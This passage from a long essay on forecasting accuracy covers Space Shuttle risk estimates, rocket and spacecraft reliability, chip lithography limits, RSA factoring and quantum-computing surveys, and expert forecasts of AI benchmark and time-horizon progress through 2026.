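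Later flights also lend some support to Silveira's argument that careful design could beat the historical average. The redesigned boosters worked on all 110 remaining flights, which would have had only a 4% chance at a failure rate of 1 in 35. But the engineers achieved this reliability after an accident had shown them which part to change.

Estimates for the Shuttle's three main engines are harder to judge. The manufacturer's engineers put the chance that the engines would cause a mission failure at 1 in 10,000, while engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center said 1 in 300. An independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100, and NASA managers again said 1 in 100,000.

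Feynman used the test record, in which the engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three of those failures in the second half. He therefore thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine ran for about 500 seconds on each mission, so the chance of a surprise was about 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

The main engines never destroyed a Shuttle in 135 flights. If the consultant's upper estimate of 2 failures in 100 flights had been right and every such failure had been fatal, the chance of that record would have been only 7%. The other estimates are all compatible with the record, so 135 flights were too few to show whether Marshall's engineers or the manufacturer's were more accurate.

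The group that checked the Shuttle's flight software had an easier task, because it could test the complete product without launching anything. Programmers first checked each new line and then progressively larger sections. A separate team then tested the finished software, looking for faults as a wary customer would. That team had found unexpected errors only about six times, and NASA treated each one as very serious. Feynman considered this system excellent and contrasted it with the boosters and engines, for which NASA had gradually relaxed its standards.

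### New rockets and mature rockets

Other rockets also failed much more often when they were new. Benjamin and colleagues report that 390 of 4,378 launches worldwide, or about 9%, failed between 1957 and 1999. The American Thor rocket failed on 5 of its 10 launches in its first year.

They divided the early risk of several rockets into dangers that engineers already understood and dangers they had missed or underestimated. The last column of the table shows the product of the two ratios.

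| Rocket | Total early risk compared with understood early risk | Understood early risk compared with mature risk | Total early risk compared with mature risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soyuz and Molniya | 10 times | 2 times | 20 times |
| Atlas | 3 times | 1.6 times | About 5 times |
| Delta | About the same | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |

Soviet engineers developed the Soyuz family under extreme time pressure. Delta's designers based it on Thor and had already replaced the parts that proved unreliable. Across the rockets studied, the chance of failure typically halved after about 40 flights. The Shuttle took ten years to make that many flights, so a new vehicle may stay in its dangerous early period for a long time.

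These ratios compare early flights with later ones, not with the designers' preflight claims. Benjamin and colleagues inferred from failure histories how much of the risk engineers had understood, so that estimate is less certain than the overall fall in failures.

They nevertheless use the results to suggest how much to raise a calculated risk before a first flight. For a familiar design developed without much time pressure, they would double it. For new technology developed in a hurry by managers who give cost or schedule at least as much weight as safety, they would multiply it by five, so a calculated risk of 1 in 500 would become 1 in 100. In the most extreme cases, they would multiply it by ten. A system with at least 125 flights and a stable failure rate would need no adjustment.

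The direction of this advice is sensible, but the multipliers depend mainly on four rocket programmes. Those programmes differed in technology, time pressure and management, so the data cannot show how much each factor matters. NASA's outside safety advisers later similarly warned Congress that the actual risk on early flights of the Space Launch System rocket and Orion capsule could be significantly higher than the calculated risk, but they did not give a multiplier.

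### Promised flights and costs

NASA's early forecasts of the Shuttle's cost and performance were also far too optimistic. In the early 1970s, the agency assured the White House that each Shuttle could make 100 flights, at an average cost of $7.7 million per flight, according to *The Space Shuttle Program*, which cites the Columbia accident investigators. The five Shuttles that reached space averaged 27 flights each, and the busiest, Discovery, made 39. Together they flew four or five times a year.

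Adjusted for inflation, $7.7 million in 1971 was worth about $43 million in 2011, when the programme ended. The whole programme cost more than $1 billion per flight. That figure includes development, which forecasts of the cost per flight normally leave out, but the gap is too large for development to explain. Much of the money went on staff and facilities that NASA needed however often it flew, so flying less often than planned also made each flight more expensive.

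The short life of the main engines was one reason for the low flight rate. Their designers aimed for 55 missions, but by 1986 engineers were replacing the high-pressure fuel pumps after three or four missions' worth of running and the oxygen pumps after five or six. NASA had built the whole engine at once instead of first testing its materials and parts thoroughly. When a turbine blade cracked, finding the cause was expensive, and fixing it could require redesigning much of the engine.

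### Technology readiness and late spacecraft

NASA introduced technology readiness levels in the 1980s to describe how far a technology has developed. The scale runs from 1, when scientists have observed the basic principles, to 9, when the finished system has worked on a real mission. The IEA uses a similar eleven-step scale for energy technologies. To assign a level, experts judge what engineers have already demonstrated, which should be easier than forecasting a completion date.

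Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, tested whether readiness levels could predict delays. For 28 NASA programmes, they compared the readiness level at the start with how far each programme overran its first schedule. A programme planned for four years that took six, for example, overran by 50%. Each programme's level was an average over its components, weighted by cost and rounded down. The last column gives the largest overrun according to a curve they fitted to the worst cases.

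| Level at start | What engineers had demonstrated | Average overrun | Largest overrun (fitted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Components in a laboratory | 78% | 209% |
| 5 | Components in realistic conditions | 57% | 118% |
| 6 | A prototype in realistic conditions | 20% | 67% |
| 7 | A prototype in space | 19% | 38% |
| 8 | A finished, qualified system | 7% | 21% |

Programmes that started with less mature technology had much longer delays on average. The average delay fell most between technology readiness levels 5 and 6, which supports the congressional auditors' advice not to start building a spacecraft until its technologies have reached level 6 or 7.

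The levels were much less useful for predicting how late a particular programme would be. At every level, at least one programme finished almost on time, and a programme starting at level 4 might be punctual or take three times as long as planned. Dubos and colleagues report that their curve explains 94% of the variation, but they calculated this from the five averages rather than the 28 individual programmes. Each average covers about six programmes, so one very late spacecraft could change it considerably. The data also exclude programmes that NASA cancelled, because these had no final duration.

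*An Analysis of TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models* (Kenley and El-Khoury, 2012) found the same shortage of data in this field. One NASA data set on how long technologies took to move between readiness levels covered only 18 technologies. A few very slow projects can distort the average of such a small sample, so the paper recommends using medians and reporting how uncertain they are.

Dubos and colleagues suggest that planners choose a schedule margin according to how much risk of delay they will accept. For a programme starting at level 6, they calculate that adding 30% to the first estimate leaves a 50% chance of finishing late, and adding 43% leaves a 20% chance. These figures assume that overruns follow a bell curve, which the data were too sparse to confirm.

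## How well have experts foreseen new kinds of computers?

Forecasters have done better in computing than in most fields, as the scoring of Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list of forecasts showed. One likely reason is that chips improved at a steady rate for decades, so anyone who extended the trend did well. Experts did much worse when they predicted that a method was near its limit or that a problem would stay hard.

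### Moore's law

In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on the most complex chips had been doubling about every year. He assumed this would continue for another ten years, a thousandfold increase, and predicted chips with about 64,000 components in 1975. Moore later said he had not expected much precision, but the industry came within about a factor of two of his figure. He then revised his forecast to a doubling every two years, and chipmakers kept roughly to that pace for decades.

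This record is only partly a test of foresight, because the forecast helped to fulfil itself. A chipmaker that expected its rivals to double the density of their chips in two years had to plan its own products for that date, and its suppliers had to have the machines ready. From the 1990s the industry wrote these expectations into shared roadmaps, which set targets for each generation of chips and listed the problems to solve first. But setting a target is not enough if nobody knows how to reach it. NASA's managers had a target of one Shuttle loss in 100,000 flights, but adopting it did not make the Shuttle safe.

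The roadmaps were less reliable about which tools chipmakers would use. According to one from the 1990s, described by the trade-press writer Griff Resor, chipmakers would stop printing circuits with ordinary optical methods after two more generations, in six years. They would then need X-rays, electrons, ions or extreme ultraviolet light to make features of 0.10 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). The industry soon skipped one of the planned generations and kept using ordinary optical methods.

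### The limits of printing with light

In optical lithography, a machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating on the chip. Experts had been forecasting the end of this method since 1977. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, traced their forecasts using trade journals and interviews with over a hundred people in the industry. The forecasts relied on a correct formula:

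smallest feature = *k* × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures lens size, and *k* depends on the coating, the optics and how well the factory controls the process. In the late 1970s, experts took *k* to be about 1 and thought 0.24 micrometres was the shortest practical wavelength.

They also thought that lenses could not usefully get larger, because a larger lens keeps the image sharp over a smaller depth. That depth is 0.5 × wavelength / aperture², and manufacturers wanted it to be at least three times the smallest feature, which is wavelength / aperture. This limits the aperture to 0.5/3, or about 0.167, whatever the wavelength. The smallest possible feature was therefore about 1.4 micrometres.

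| Assumptions | *k* | Aperture | Smallest feature at a wavelength of 0.24 micrometres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s forecast | 1.0 | 0.167 | 1.44 micrometres |
| Factories accept a depth equal to the smallest feature | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.48 micrometres |
| Coatings and process control also improve | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 micrometres |

In their formula, the experts had treated the practices of their time as physical limits. The leading machines of the 1970s used mirrors, which are very hard to build with an aperture above 0.167. Newer machines used glass lenses, which the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon found ways to make much larger. Chipmakers also learned to work with a smaller depth of focus, and better coatings reduced *k* to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories.

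By 1994 experts had moved the expected limit of optical methods to about 0.2 micrometres and expected other methods to take over the most advanced chips within three or four years. They were wrong again, as optical methods later reached the 14-nanometre generation, according to the trade blog SemiWiki. That is nominally 0.014 micrometres, although such labels no longer matched the size of any feature on the chip. Chipmakers did not adopt extreme ultraviolet light for their finest layers until about 2019.

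The lithography case shows that experts in a field can repeat the same mistake for decades, even after earlier forecasts have visibly failed. But Henderson studied lithography because its forecasts had failed, so the case can't show how often experts are wrong about limits.

Henderson also warns that a belief in a limit can be self-fulfilling, because companies stop investing in the old technology. That did not happen here, perhaps because enough companies kept improving lenses while others worked on replacements.

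### When experts expected too much

The experts who expected optical lithography to end also expected X-rays or electron beams to replace it. IBM alone spent over $1 billion on X-ray lithography. The experts were right that these methods could produce finer detail. The engineer Fabian Pease recalls that researchers had made a 10-nanometre feature with an electron beam by about 1963. But a narrow beam draws slowly, so manufacturers used electron beams to make masks rather than to mass-produce chips.

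According to SemiWiki, X-ray lithography machines needed a particle accelerator as their source and a fragile mask the same size as the finished pattern. Optical machines could use a mask about five times larger and shrink the image. The features that X-ray machines had to produce also kept getting smaller. The first machines were designed for features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, but by 1994 they needed to reach about 0.1 micrometres to replace optical machines.

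Pease concludes that a new technology must be ten times better than an established one to displace it. The number is only a rule of thumb, but it guards against the common error of comparing the new technology's future performance with the old one's present performance.

Japan's Fifth Generation project had similar trouble. In 1982 the government began a ten-year programme to build computers that would use many processors at once to draw logical conclusions. The researchers built working machines, but these did not become the next generation of commercial computers, partly because ordinary processors had improved so much. The project is weaker evidence about forecasting than X-ray lithography, because its goals were ambitions meant to attract support and nobody attached probabilities to them.

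### Breaking codes with ordinary computers

RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of factoring, or finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a larger one. In 1977 its inventors published a 129-digit number, now called RSA-129, in Martin Gardner's magazine column and offered $100 to anyone who could decode a message encrypted with it. One of them, Ronald Rivest, estimated that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years. In 1994 a team with about 600 volunteers factored RSA-129 after eight months of work.

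Faster computers can't explain most of this gap. Even on computers a million times faster, the work would have taken 40 billion years. The estimate assumed that nobody would find a much better algorithm, but in 1981 the mathematician Carl Pomerance devised the quadratic sieve. It collects many numerical relationships and combines them to find the factors. Separate computers can collect the relationships, so volunteers could share the work.

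A later forecast erred in the other direction. In 2009 a team factored RSA-768, a 768-bit number (232 digits). The record had been 512 bits in 1999 and 663 bits in 2005, so it had grown by 256 bits in ten years, and another 256 would make 1,024. ScienceBlog's *New record in the area of prime number decomposition* extended this trend and called it reasonable to expect that 1,024-bit keys would be similarly vulnerable within a decade.

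Instead, the factoring record grew by only 61 bits in the next ten years, reaching 829 bits in February 2020 (SciTechDaily; Gudipati, 2026, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*). Eric Lu broke that record on 3 September 2026 by factoring RSA-260, which has 862 bits.

Public factoring records may understate what is possible, because a government could factor a larger number in secret and academics may not want to pay for the computing time. The 2009 forecast was also part of a warning to adopt longer keys, and switching early cost much less than switching late would have.

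RSA-260 is much easier to break than the 2,048-bit keys in common use. In *New RSA number factored*, Cook puts an 862-bit key, the size of RSA-260, at a security level of 74 bits, meaning that breaking it takes about as much work as trying 2^74 keys. A 2,048-bit key is usually rated at 112 bits, which means about 275 billion times as much work.

### Surveys about quantum computers

A quantum computer could factor such a key much faster, using an algorithm that the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1 but are easily disturbed. Since 2019, Michele Mosca and Marco Piani of the security company evolutionQ have asked specialists every year how likely it is that someone will build a quantum computer able to factor a 2,048-bit number in under 24 hours. The specialists choose one of seven probability ranges,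 from below 1% to above 99%, for periods of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years.

Only the shortest forecasts can be checked so far. *2021 Quantum Threat Timeline Report* (Mosca and Piani, 2022) asked 46 experts in 2021 how likely it was that a quantum computer able to break widely used encryption would be built within five years, a period that ends in 2026. Twenty-five put the chance below 1%, 11 between 1% and 5%, nine between 5% and 30%, and one at about 50%. The average is 2% using the low end of each range and 9% using the high end. No such machine exists, so the panel was right to think it unlikely.

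This was an easy question, however, since someone who simply said "no" would have had a perfect Brier score of zero. The 46 answers also provide only one test, because they all address the same question. Mosca (2015), writing alone, was less cautious and estimated a one-in-seven chance that RSA-2048 would be broken by 2026 and a one-in-two chance by 2031. RSA-2048 remaining unbroken in 2026 is quite compatible with a one-in-seven chance, so the 2031 estimate will be a better test.

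The ten-year forecasts from 2019 run until 2029. Until then, researchers can only examine how the answers have changed. The table shows the average of the experts' answers, using the lowest value in the range each expert chose. The figures come from the 2021 report, Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2022*, their 2024 edition and their *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*.

| Edition | Experts | Within 10 years, at least | Within 15 years, at least |
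|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 46 | 17% | 38% |
| 2022 | 40 | 10% | 31% |
| 2024 | 32 | 19% | 39% |
| 2025 | 26 | 28% | 51% |

The ten-year average based on the top of each range rose from 27% in 2022 to 34% in 2024 and 49% in 2025. Mosca and Piani say the experts now believe the timeline has accelerated.

But "within ten years" refers to a later date in each edition, so the percentages should rise even if nobody changes their mind. The 2021 panel gave an average probability of at least 38% for a machine by about 2036, and the 2025 panel gave at least 28%. By this measure, experts became more optimistic after 2022 but remained less optimistic than in 2021. Marin Ivezic (2026), a security consultant who reviewed the latest edition, interprets Mosca and Piani as not treating the earlier, higher figures as evidence of a slowdown. They attribute the dip in 2022 and 2023 partly to tighter funding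 after the pandemic.

Changes in the panel also make the editions hard to compare. From 2019 to 2021, the average ten-year forecast rose for the panel as a whole but fell among the 21 experts who had taken part every time. Ivezic adds that the 2025 panel included nobody based in China and was so small that if two or three people changed their answers, the results could shift enough to make headlines.

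That last criticism seems overstated. If one expert on a 26-person panel moved from the "below 30%" range to the "about 50%" range (30% to 70%), the panel's upper average would rise by only 1.5 percentage points. The 15-point rise between 2024 and 2025 would require about ten such moves, although replacing cautious experts with optimistic ones could have the same effect. Mosca and Piani also disclose that evolutionQ sells protection against quantum attacks, so the company benefits if customers believe such attacks are near.

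### How large a machine would need to be

Engineers have also estimated how many qubits such a computer would need. Because qubits make frequent errors, a design must combine many physical qubits into each reliable "logical" qubit. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) presented a design that used 20 million physical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) reduced this to under a million.

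| | 2019 design | 2025 design |
|---|---|---|
| Physical qubits | 20 million | Under 1 million |
| Logical qubits | About 6,200 | About 1,400 |
| Main logical operations (Toffoli gates) | 2.6 billion | 6.5 billion |
| Running time | 8 hours | About 5 days |

The two designs make the same assumptions about hardware, so the reduction came entirely from better algorithms and error correction. Part of it came from using fewer qubits for longer. The 2019 design needs 160 million qubit-hours, and the 2025 design, at a million qubits for five days, needs 120 million. A smaller machine is still an advance, since building enough good qubits is the main obstacle. But the 2025 machine would be too slow to count as a success in Mosca and Piani's survey, where the limit is 24 hours. Several of the experts had said in 2021 that changing the limit to a month would hardly affect their answers, because anyone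 who could build the slower machine would soon build a faster one.

Estimates fell further in 2026. According to *4,099 Qubits*, a February design called the Pinnacle Architecture needs under 100,000 physical qubits, and a March study of computers made from neutral atoms proposes as few as 10,000 atoms. Nobody has built any of these machines. The 2026 designs use different hardware or error-correcting codes, so they do not directly extend the 2019–2025 comparison.

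Ivezic considers the expert survey valuable but not sufficient, because new results can make it outdated before it comes out. He recommends also tracking measurable engineering progress, including published qubit estimates. These estimates reflect new results sooner than a survey does, but they don't give a date, so someone must still predict how quickly engineers will build better machines and how much further the number of qubits required will fall.

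### Extending a trend or foreseeing a method

People can extend a trend without knowing how the next improvement will work. Moore could be right about the chips of 1975 without designing them. But anyone who says that light can't print smaller features on chips, or that a code will take quadrillions of years to break, is also predicting that nobody will find a better method, and expertise in the existing methods doesn't help much with that prediction.

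Forecasts based on trends can also fail, because improvements may not keep arriving at the same rate. The forecast for 1,024-bit keys failed partly because no later breakthrough in factoring on ordinary computers matched the number field sieve, the algorithm used to set the RSA-768 record.

Forecasters can allow for new methods without knowing what they will be. In the 2021 survey, the quantum computing researcher Dave Bacon expected breakthroughs in both algorithms and hardware to make the task easier than people then believed. The fall in qubit estimates has so far supported the prediction about algorithms. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2026) recalls warning in 2023 against ignoring advances in algorithms. At the time, Bernstein gave a 50% chance that a secret quantum computer would break RSA-2048 by 2029 and the same chance that a public one would do so by 2032.

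RSA's inventors also allowed for future progress in their original paper, recommending numbers of about 200 digits. The first 200-digit challenge number was not factored until 2005, 11 years after RSA-129.

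## How accurate have forecasts of AI systems been?

In the 1950s and 1960s, leading AI researchers expected machines to match human abilities far too soon. Since about 2020, most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They have erred in both directions about revenue, hardware and public opinion.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala later studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). Many forecasters, whenever they were writing, expected it 15 to 25 years later, so the predicted date kept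 receding, as it did for fusion power. Experts and non-experts predicted similar dates.

Researchers then began to poll groups of experts instead of collecting published predictions. Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The respondents expected superintelligence to follow high-level machine intelligence in less than 30 years. Nobody can score that forecast until high-level machine intelligence exists, so the evidence about accuracy comes from narrower questions with closer deadlines.

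### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 domain experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for giving persuasive reasons as well as accurate forecasts. Participants last changed their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

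By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
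| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

By contrast, both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from domain experts. Direct air capture plants removed 0.01 million tons of carbon dioxide that year. The median forecasts were 0.32 million tons from superforecasters and 0.60 million from domain experts, 32 and 60 times the actual amount. Energy planners were also usually too optimistic about new kinds of plant.

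Domain experts expected more progress in AI and climate technology than superforecasters did, which made the experts more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

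Individual forecasters did not beat two baseline forecasts, "no change" and "the trend continues". The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change baseline must have done badly on the AI benchmarks, so its good overall score does not justify using it for AI. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change baseline and no evidence that they beat the trend baseline.

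The tournament's organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views about long-term dangers deserved more trust. But the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. This is only weak evidence that no link exists, because participants differed so little in accuracy that 38 questions could easily have failed to identify the better forecasters. Either way, nobody can use these scores to settle the argument between people who think AI could cause human extinction and people who do not.

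### What AI researchers expected

The largest surveys of AI specialists cover more distant events. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. Respondents were asked when tasks from a list of 39 would become feasible, meaning one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement the task in less than a year if it chose to. About 250 people gave estimates for each task. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

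One of the 39 tasks was to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. The combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do this by about 2050, the latest date for any task. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated, computer-checked solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. The table compares this and three other forecasts with what AI systems had done by late 2026.

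| Task | Date with a 50% chance | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build a payment processing site from scratch | 2028 or earlier | AI agents had built larger programs |
| Research and write a high-quality machine learning paper | About 2042 | Unclear |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | About 2045 | Done |
| Solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2050 | Solution published in September 2026 |

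*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports the mathematical results and adds that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. The larger programs include a web browser and a C compiler, which turns code into instructions for a computer. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that such programs would take people weeks or months to write.

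Scoring these forecasts in 2026 makes the researchers look more cautious than they were, because of the early-scoring bias that Lehmann described. A fairer test will be possible after 2028, using every task that the researchers thought AI had at least a 50% chance of achieving by then.

Even so, the Millennium Prize forecast was bad. If researchers thought a solution was equally likely in each remaining year, their 50% chance within 27 years implied about a 7% chance in the first three. In December 2024, 21 months before OpenAI published its solution, a survey of over 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054, according to Todd, so a further year of progress had not made the specialists more optimistic.

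Other forecasters came closer. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), the median forecast from 17 people was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. Their question was also stricter, because it required the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the problems by 2040. The panel disagreed widely, with a quarter of the experts giving 81% or more and another quarter giving 30% or less (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, 2026).

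Researchers' forecasts of human-level AI depend heavily on the wording of the question. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. The two dates should be close, because an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. Respondents also gave later dates when Grace and colleagues named a year and asked for a probability than when they named a probability and asked for a year. For the question about tasks, the 50% date was 34 years away with the first method and 17 years away with the second.

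The combined survey forecast for when AI would reach human-level performance on all tasks barely changed between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in 2023. Over that last year, the forecasts for 32 individual tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. *Forecasting AI Progress*, based on a 2019 survey, reports that people who had also answered in 2016 moved their combined forecast later, from 2062 to 2076.

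Some of this movement comes from how analysts process the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that they must choose which curve to fit to each response and how to combine the curves. Only 15% of the researchers with working email addresses replied to the 2023 survey, but Grace and colleagues looked for signs that this had distorted the results and found no large effect.

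### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Every month since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked for new forecasts from a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers and superforecasters. It has also put the same questions to members of the public. The questions have both near and distant deadlines, so some of the panel's forecasts can be scored sooner than those in the researcher surveys.

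The median expert underestimated early progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts made from late November to 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on the hardest problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%.

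The jump from 7% to 33% was smaller than it looks because the set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost 7 percentage points. The four leading models had each solved one problem, but together they had solved three different ones, or 20% of the set. GPT-5.2 solved five, or 33%.

A better test is the panel's forecast of a measure published by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 80% time horizon as the length of task it should complete successfully 80% of the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and most of the tasks involve software. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

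The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts made between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which already exceeded the public's year-end forecast and was only 18 minutes below the experts' forecast.

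Extrapolating the recent trend would have been more accurate than the panel's forecast. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), the 50% time horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, and METR describes the 50% and 80% trends as very similar. Starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April, that rate gives about 6 hours by the end of December, but the panel expected little more than one doubling in that period. The median forecast date for an 8-hour horizon was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. At the recent rate, a model with a 3-hour horizon in May would be followed by one with an 8-hour horizon by about the start of November 2026.

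Nobody yet knows exactly how large the panel's error is. According to Metavert, METR had published no 80% figure for the models that followed as of October 2026. METR also warns that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks behind these figures. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. Metavert also reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on those long tasks as illegitimate.

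The newest results do not settle the forecast either. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgment. For example, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

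Even a perfectly measured time horizon would be hard to extrapolate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty was nearly regular, so this casts more doubt on comparisons with early models than on the recent trend.

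### Experts, superforecasters and company leaders

Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when leaders predicted something would happen in six months, someone who expected it to take between six and 18 months "would have done pretty well".

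Todd made the same error despite being unusually optimistic about AI. In August 2025 Todd joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and forecast that the best system would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. Todd had expected a score around that level in 2030. Todd's forecast of 6 hours for METR's 80% horizon looks much more accurate.

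Todd gives two explanations. AI began improving faster in 2024, but in early 2025 it was unclear whether this would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. When scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% may take about as much improvement in the AI as a later rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees the first rise and expects the next to be another two points will predict a score that is far too low.

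The ranking of groups is less certain than the individual figures. Many of the comparisons come from the panel that Todd belonged to, so they are not independent of the panel's own misses. Company leaders also rarely give probabilities, and a scorer has to decide which of their remarks to count. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent public forecasts about AI, and five had been settled by September 2026. Of those five, only the Mathematical Olympiad forecast came true. The other four all overestimated how quickly AI would advance. They include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021.

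The ledger is a selection of the "loudest" predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence of how accurate leaders' forecasts are in general. But Hinton's forecast has missed by much more than 18 months, and Todd's rule for adjusting leaders' dates would not have corrected it.

### Benchmark scores and real-world effects

Forecasters have made different errors about test scores than about AI's effects on the world. The first good evidence came from a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, which Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 tournament questions, out of 111, that had clear answers by June 2023.

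The Metaculus forecasters underestimated benchmark scores. They overestimated computing power and the number of new research papers, and slightly overestimated economic indicators such as technology companies' market value, though the economic error could be due to chance. Prieto found no bias across all the questions combined. About 70% of the combined forecasts beat a guess that spread probability evenly across the possible range, but the average score was well below the average for comparable Metaculus questions. When the forecasts were too optimistic, they were often far too optimistic.

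Prieto is cautious about treating these results as evidence of a gap between AI's abilities and its effects. Some of the questions were poor measures of AI progress. One group concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions were also settled before or soon after ChatGPT appeared.

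Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a later survey, in which 421 people made predictions around the start of 2025 for the end of that year. Their errors about money were in the opposite direction from the earlier ones.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
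| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
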